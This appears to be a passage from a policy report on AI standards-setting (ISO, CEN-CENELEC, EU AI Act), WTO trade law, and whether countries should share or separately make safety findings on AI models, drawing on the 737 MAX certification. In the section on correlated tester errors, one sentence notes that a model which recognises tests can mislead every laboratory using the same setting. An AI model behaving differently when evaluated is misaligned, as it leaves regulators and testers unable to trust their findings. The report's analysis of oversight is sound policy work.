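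A national body usually proposes a project. Work starts if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote agree and at least five of them promise experts. These experts, usually paid by their employers, write a draft and revise it until no important group maintains a serious objection, which ISO calls consensus. All national bodies can then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries and no others voted, a result of 21 to 9 would meet the first condition but fail the second. A *technical specification*, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, has to meet only the first.

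The European bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose members come from 34 countries, set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. National bodies collect public comments on each draft and vote on it, then vote formally on the final text. At least 55 per cent of the votes must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65 per cent of the combined population of those voting. Members must then publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, which ISO does not require of its members.

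The European committee, JTC 21, can adopt an ISO standard or write one jointly with ISO. But the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to jointly develop two key standards for the AI Act.

### When following a standard counts as obeying the law

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out general requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and its officials attend the drafting meetings as observers. Officials then check the finished text against the law. If they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

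If a company follows such a *harmonised standard*, authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise (a *presumption of conformity*). A company may use another method but must prove that the method is good enough. A provider of biometric systems that follows the standards in full can also assess itself instead of paying a notified body to do so.

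The Commission has requested standards covering eight articles of the AI Act but has so far cited only one standard, which covers quality management. If a company that sells software for sorting job applications follows that standard, regulators must presume that its quality system satisfies Article 17. They can still find that the software is inaccurate or discriminates against women, because other articles cover those faults.

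### Late standards and a new timetable

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act became law. By February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

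CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

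National bodies received the quality management standard, EN 18286, for comment in October 2025 and approved it in June 2026. The Commission's reference to it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was 41 months after the original request. Standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and the quality of training data were still in development that month. The Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. It refers their developers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

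In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because the standards were late, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which were due to apply in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

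Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. Whether it gained enough depends on the remaining drafts. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, another standard would have to enter public enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027, although the shortcut could save some months.

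### Management standards and test methods

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that firms are unsure which to follow. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists 44 published documents from SC 42 and 18 from JTC 21 as of July 2026, with 83 more in development.

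The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, is a *management standard*. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit itself. Two companies can both be certified even if one's chatbot gives dangerous answers ten times as often as the other's. EN 18286 is also a management standard. The Commission considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act but found its concept of risk too different from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights.

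A *test-method standard* says what to measure, under what conditions, and how to score and report the result. If the two laboratories that counted 30 and 4 usable answers from the chemistry assistant had followed the same one, they could have compared their results directly. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 would not have made those results comparable.

There appear to be no published ISO/IEC or European test-method standards for the most advanced general-purpose models. The closest work is in the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI and in a separate project on language systems.

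| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verifying and validating AI systems | Final draft in 2026 |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | In development |
| 42119-8 | Quality and safety of systems that generate text | Draft in mid-2026 |
| 23282 | Accuracy of language-processing systems | In development in July 2026 |

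Singapore proposed 42119-8, which focuses on benchmarks and red teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. ISO says the document will also cover how to analyse and interpret results, which the International Network's 2026 guidance leaves out. None of the five is about a specific dangerous ability, such as help with hacking or chemical weapons.

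When officials review a harmonised standard, they use a checklist to assess whether its tests are reproducible and whether its requirements apply to the product instead of the company. EN 18286 could hardly meet the second criterion, because Article 17 regulates how companies organise their work. The later standards on accuracy and cybersecurity will be a better test of whether European standards can make findings comparable.

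### International standards in trade law

Two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements give international standards legal weight. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers technical rules for goods and the procedures for checking them. Governments must base such rules on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. If a safety rule follows an international standard, a WTO panel presumes that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

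In 2002, the EU lost a case that Peru had brought under this agreement. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters, while the standard of the UN's Codex Alimentarius Commission allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for other species, including one that Peru exported.

The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers food safety and animal and plant diseases. A food-safety measure that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A government may choose stricter protection but must base it on a scientific risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, the government may act provisionally while it looks for more.

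### The beef hormone dispute

Farmers in the United States and Canada give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community, now the EU, banned the practice and from 1989 refused meat from treated animals. It argued that the hormones could cause cancer, that no level of residues was known to be safe, and that inspectors could not ensure farmers used them properly.

The United States and Canada relied on a 1987 finding by the joint FAO/WHO committee on food additives and veterinary drugs. The committee had concluded that residues of three natural hormones were unlikely to be a hazard if farmers used the hormones properly, and it had set safe doses for two synthetic ones. Codex adopted standards on this basis in 1995, by 33 votes to 29. It had no standard for the sixth hormone in the dispute, melengestrol acetate.

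The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the case, known as *EC–Hormones*, in January 1998 and accepted several of Europe's general arguments. It held that a government may aim for more protection than Codex provides, may rely on a respected minority of scientists, and does not have to put a number on the risk. Departing from a standard does not shift the burden of proof, so the complaining country must first make its case.

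Europe lost because its studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but had not examined residues in the meat it banned, which came from cattle treated to speed their growth. One scientist advising the panel estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, one of them because of such meat. The Appellate Body found this insufficient to support the ban because he had not based the estimate on his own studies of the residues.

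Europe kept the ban. In 1999, WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year and Canada against C$11.3 million, and Washington put 100 per cent duties on products such as Roquefort cheese. Europe commissioned 17 new studies, and in 2003 it made the ban permanent for one natural hormone, oestradiol, saying it causes cancer, and provisional for the other five. It then argued that the sanctions should end.

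In 2008 the Appellate Body said it could not determine whether the new ban was lawful. It found that the panel had treated Europe unfairly by consulting two experts who had worked on the joint committee's evaluations, which Europe was disputing. It also held that a panel should review whether a government's risk assessment rests on coherent reasoning and respectable science, not decide for itself which science is correct. This resembles the deference that national courts give to agencies.

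Europe and the United States settled without agreeing on the facts. Under a 2009 deal, Europe let in more hormone-free beef without duty, and the United States lifted its sanctions by 2011. Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef remains in force.

### Which trade rules could reach AI

The duty to assess risk that decided *EC–Hormones* comes from the SPS agreement, which does not cover chatbots or cars. The TBT agreement covers goods, including cars with driver assistance and medical devices that contain AI. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT committee in 2021, which suggests it thought the agreement might apply to at least part of the law.

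A chatbot that people use over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's services agreement has a weaker rule on standards. A panel takes into account the international standards that a country applies, but only in sectors that the country has opened to foreign suppliers. Whether downloadable model weights are goods or services is unsettled. A government can also invoke national security, as the United States probably would if another country challenged its export controls on AI.

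Whether a standard counts as international also depends on who issued it. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to all WTO members. ISO and IEC probably qualify. CEN and CENELEC do not, because only European countries can be full members. The International Network, which has ten members, does not qualify either. Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 may fall outside the TBT agreement, which covers products and how companies make them.

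If SC 42 published a method for testing how well driver-assistance systems detect pedestrians, and the EU required a different one, Japan could complain that the EU had ignored an international standard. Under the sardine ruling, Japan would have to show that the SC 42 method was an effective and appropriate way to meet the EU's aims. A panel would not have to decide which method measured detection more accurately.

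A government that wins a trade dispute might not get much relief, because the losing government can stall the ruling by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed on a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

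### Who writes the standards

*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM, Oracle and Huawei as deeply involved in AI standards. It argues that the companies favour weak standards that could undermine the AI Act, and that independent experts are outnumbered and underfunded. The Commission replied that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

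Outsiders cannot check either side's account. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the Commission holds no official statistics. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman sided with the critics on openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the Commission maintains that this right does not cover drafts or minutes.

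Poorer countries have formal votes but often lack the money and staff to use them. The programme for JTC 1's May 2026 meeting in São Paulo lists 25 participating countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Twelve are in western or northern Europe, two are in Africa (Nigeria and South Africa), and one is in Latin America (Brazil). A test that these members design may work badly for languages and conditions they seldom encounter. For example, the International Network found that AI judges misgraded answers in Telugu.

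The United States and China compete for influence over standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Neither country can pass an ISO standard alone, since each has one vote. SC 42 has an advantage over the International Network because China takes part in SC 42 but not in the Network.

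Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council (2024), urged the government testers to take their evaluation work to SC 42 and similar bodies. The testers know more about eliciting dangerous abilities than most committee members, and an ISO version of their methods could gain the legal weight that the Network's guidance lacks. They might not have to draft a standard from scratch, because JTC 1 lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification for a direct vote, and national bodies can do the same with existing standards.

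Speed is the main objection. After 41 months, a method designed around today's models could be useless for the models then on the market. Standards could avoid some of this by covering only the parts of a test that change slowly, such as record-keeping and the calculation of uncertainty. Testers could then update the questions and prompts themselves. This division would also keep hazardous questions out of a document that anyone can buy. (ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO (2025), the published overview of AI testing.)

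## One shared finding or several independent ones

Standards could eventually give AI testers in every country the same method. Governments would still have to choose between accepting one tester's finding everywhere and having several testers examine the same model separately. Medicines regulators chose to make separate findings, although the FDA and the EMA end up agreeing on nearly every drug they both review.

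### The case for a shared finding

Companies usually base their argument on cost. CSIS raised this point about AI, and aircraft makers have similar complaints. Broderick's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* quotes a letter in which an industry group told aviation regulators that their inconsistent readings of a common rule had forced late changes to cockpit alerts "without realizing safety benefits".

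A company that can choose its tester has a reason to choose the most lenient one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want standard contract terms to stop AI developers from shopping for favourable auditors. A single shared finding would leave companies no choice of tester.

A shared finding would also make it clearer to developers what they have to do. If the British and American governments had agreed on one finding about Claude Fable 5 and published their criteria, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to show.

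Many countries cannot test advanced models at all. Without a finding from abroad, they would have only the developer's account. The World Health Organization encourages small medicines regulators to rely on foreign assessments for the same reason.

### The case for several findings

Brundage and colleagues also give reasons for having more than one tester. They do not want the public to depend on companies checking their own work, or entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise or move too slowly. They propose many private auditors who work to common standards, under a supervisory body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their scheme would share the standard but not the finding. (Brundage heads an institute that promotes such audits.)

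Regulators can also be *captured*, meaning they come to serve the industry they oversee, and governments can pressure them. If CAISI had been the world's only tester when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, other countries would have had no findings.

A second finding can also reveal a weak step in the first. When Germany's BfR rejected the European safe dose for bisphenol A, it drew attention to a conversion factor based on weak data. If there had been a single agreed number, readers would have had much less reason to examine that factor.

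### Jasanoff on why people trust a finding

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, has spent decades studying why governments with similar science reach different decisions. In *Civic Epistemologies*, she uses the term *civic epistemology* for the "culturally specific ways in which publics expect" the state to produce, test and use knowledge.

Jasanoff's first project compared how the United States and three European countries regulated cancer-causing chemicals. Officials everywhere had incomplete evidence, but they justified their decisions differently. American regulators relied more on formal models and numbers than Europeans did, according to her *Risk and Regulation*. She later compared Britain, Germany and the United States on biotechnology and found systematic differences over abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetic modification (Jasanoff 2005,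 *In the democracies of DNA*).

In *Designs on Nature*, Jasanoff argues that Americans tend to trust a claim that has survived an open contest between opposing experts. The British have tended to trust experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans to trust committees that represent the relevant institutions and interests. The difference in how American and German courts choose experts fits this pattern.

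If she is right, a shared finding has to come from one public's way of establishing facts, and other publics may not accept it. *Creating Regulatory Harmony*, a study of how the OECD agreed on its chemical tests around 1980, concludes that the common framework in effect determined whose practices would guide regulators throughout the industrialised world. American officials, companies and environmental groups did not have equal access to the negotiations.

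Jasanoff's account explains why people accept findings, but a government cannot use it to determine which finding is correct, since a public can trust a wrong one. The disagreement over bisphenol A also came mostly from technical choices, and national culture does little to explain it. A government could even protect its own industry and call the result a cultural difference. Still, her work gives testers a good reason to share their evidence as well as their verdict, because each country could then examine the evidence in the way its own public trusts.

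### What extra testers add

Suppose each tester misses a real danger 20 per cent of the time and flags a harmless model as dangerous 10 per cent of the time. If every country relies on the same tester, they all face those error rates. With three testers whose errors are independent, the error rates depend on how governments combine the findings.

If any one of the three can block a model, a dangerous one gets through only when all three miss the danger, and a harmless one gets through only when none raises a false alarm:

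dangerous models missed = 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent

harmless models blocked = 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent

If it takes a majority to block a model, the group is wrong when two or three testers are:

dangerous models missed = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent

harmless models blocked = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
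| One shared tester | 20% | 10% |
| Three testers, any one can block | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three testers, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three testers, the company needs only one approval | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Three testers who always make the same errors | 20% | 10% |

A majority vote catches more dangerous models than a single tester and blocks fewer harmless ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. Letting any one tester block a model would catch about two more of them than a single tester would, but it would also block about 15 more harmless ones. That rule is better than a single tester only if missing a dangerous model is at least eight times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

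In the fourth row of the table, a company can try all three testers and needs approval from only one. It will sell a dangerous model almost half the time, so extra testers increase the risk.

Usually, though, each country decides only for its own market. If three countries test separately and ignore one another's results, a dangerous model goes on sale in at least one of them 48.8 per cent of the time, but in all three only 0.8 per cent of the time. With a shared tester, it goes on sale in all three 20 per cent of the time and otherwise in none. Either way, it goes on sale in an average of 0.6 countries. Separate testing therefore spreads the risk without reducing it when a product, such as an unsafe car, does harm mainly where it is sold. It is worse than shared testing if the model helps criminals attack computers abroad, since approval in one country may be enough for them to get it. Countries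 benefit from separate tests only if a warning from one makes the others look again.

### Why AI testers make the same mistakes

The gain from extra testers also shrinks quickly if their errors are related. If a shared fault makes all three testers give the same answer in one case in ten, and their errors are otherwise independent, the share of dangers missed under the any-one-can-block rule rises from 0.8 to 2.7 per cent. If the shared fault affects half of all cases, the share missed rises to 10.4 per cent.

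AI testers can make the same errors because they share tools and benchmarks. Institutes in several countries use Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI, so a bug in it could affect all of them. They also use the same public benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that benchmark use concentrates on a few well-known datasets. If developers train their models on similar questions, every tester who uses those datasets will overestimate the models' abilities. Hiding the questions may only partly solve this. In the paper's simulated market of AI companies, testers and customers, hidden questions brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test on real markets.

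Testers also depend on the same companies. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They propose four levels of audit assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. If a developer leaves a dangerous ability out of its briefing, three auditors who rely on that briefing may all overlook it. A model that recognises tests can likewise mislead every laboratory that uses the same setting.

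Errors by testers in different countries are only partly correlated because the testers write their own prompts, use different human graders and have different amounts of time. A common protocol would remove some of that variety and make the testers more likely to miss the same thing.

### How other countries approved the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have tried both approaches with a single product. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft, and authorities elsewhere *validate* the certificate, usually by checking selected points instead of repeating the work. Boeing applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s design. In March 2017 the FAA certified it and EASA validated the certificate.

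The MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and moved the tail surface to push the nose down if that sensor indicated the nose was too high. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the European team had concentrated on the new features that others had pointed out to it, such as the engines and cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately described MCAS to the team as new or critical.

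The FAA did not understand MCAS well either. After the crashes it asked a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the certification. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's finding that the FAA's inadequate awareness of MCAS and "limited involvement" had left it unable to assess Boeing's proposals properly. In the terms of the earlier example, the American and European testers had made the same error because both depended on what Boeing told them.

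They also shared a rule that when a company modifies an old design, regulators check the changed parts and the areas those changes affect. The JATR panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that this process did not adequately cover how the changes worked together. The authorities had harmonised the rule, so a separate European check under it could have had the same gap.

Brazil's regulator, ANAC, says it evaluated the training for MAX pilots in October 2017 and began requiring training on MCAS in January 2018. European training requirements did not cover MCAS until the aircraft returned to service. ANAC's review did not find the danger of relying on one sensor, and Brazil let the aircraft fly. But it shows that an extra examiner could catch part of what the others had missed, although this did little good while other countries ignored the finding.

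### The crashes and the groundings

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had made the plane's MCAS software push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions telling pilots how to stop such movements, and EASA adopted the order the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. According to the preliminary report, its crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail surface, as the instructions required, and then could not move it by hand.

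| March 2019 | Authorities that stopped MAX flights |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 | China, Indonesia |
| Tuesday 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU, India |
| Wednesday 13 | New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Hong Kong, Canada, Brazil, the United States, Mexico |

Britain and Australia "broke convention" by ignoring the FAA's view on the Boeing 737 MAX, as Fortune (2019) put it. On Tuesday, the FAA still saw no conclusive evidence linking the two crashes. EASA grounded the aircraft that day because "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events" (Associated Press, *Which countries have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX jets*, 2019). The two positions are compatible because the agencies had different thresholds for acting on the same thin evidence.

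On Wednesday, Canada's transport minister said the aircraft's changes in height resembled those of the Lion Air flight. The FAA grounded the MAX the same day, citing new information that also pointed to similarities.

The early groundings are therefore good evidence for letting countries decide separately, but weaker evidence for having each make its own technical findings, since China and Singapore grounded the aircraft without having tested it and found the fault. The direct gain was also small because the FAA acted only two days after China, though the bans elsewhere may have hastened its decision.

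### The separate European review

In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would examine Boeing's changes itself and review the rest of the flight controls. EASA's simulator tests showed that a faulty sensor could lead crews into a procedure with an excessive workload, so Boeing rewrote the procedure. EASA had already looked before 2017 at how crews handled unreliable airspeed readings, so the new result came from examining the subject more closely. Its pilots' results in other failure scenarios did not match those in Boeing's documents. EASA also found wiring that could have moved the tail surface by itself if it failed, and Boeing had to separate the wires.

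The FAA published its approval of the modified aircraft on 20 November 2020, and EASA cleared it on 27 January 2021. By then their requirements were close. The aircraft's design was the same in both markets, and AirInsight identified two European differences: a cap that makes it easier to disconnect a distracting stall warning, and a ban on some precision approaches. Those differences alone seem too small to justify the extra ten weeks, but EASA had worked alongside the FAA, Canada and Brazil throughout, so the version the FAA approved already reflects some of its influence. EASA also got Boeing to agree to a further modification that makes the aircraft less dependent on the sensors, first for the later 737-10 and then for the MAX aircraft already in service.

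EASA's review was not completely independent, since it relied on Boeing's data and, during the pandemic, partly on other authorities' tests of one failure. But EASA asked its own questions and flew the aircraft itself.

The expert panel's members, by contrast, examined the same documents together. The FAA invited each of them to submit recommendations, whether or not the others agreed.

### Aviation since the crashes

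In January 2021 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced Europe's part in American projects, and that EASA would now judge American aircraft more independently, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The two sides kept the agreement, and its detailed procedures are still in force in a version the FAA dates to 2023 and amended in 2025. American and European regulators still use each other's work, but Europe checks more of it.

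The FAA also does more of the certification work itself. Congress tightened certification in the 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. When the FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX 7 in August, after almost a decade, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other safety-critical areas.

The FAA certified the largest 737 MAX, the MAX 10, in October 2026, but Canada and EASA were still validating it in December. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that Canadian officials had made their own test flights near Seattle and expected to finish in early 2027. Both authorities were checking safety features they had demanded after the crashes. The checks were delaying deliveries to the Canadian airline WestJet.

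Separate authorities are also open to pressure. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to decertify Canadian-built aircraft and put a 50 per cent tariff on them unless Canada certified business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. Canada's regulator certified the last two models on 23 February. The FAA had approved them only conditionally, giving Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that ice would not disrupt their fuel systems, according to Associated Press' *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026). The timing does not prove that Canada lowered its standards, since its engineers may have been close to finishing their review. But a regulator whose country depends heavily on one foreign market may find it harder to refuse approval than an international body would.
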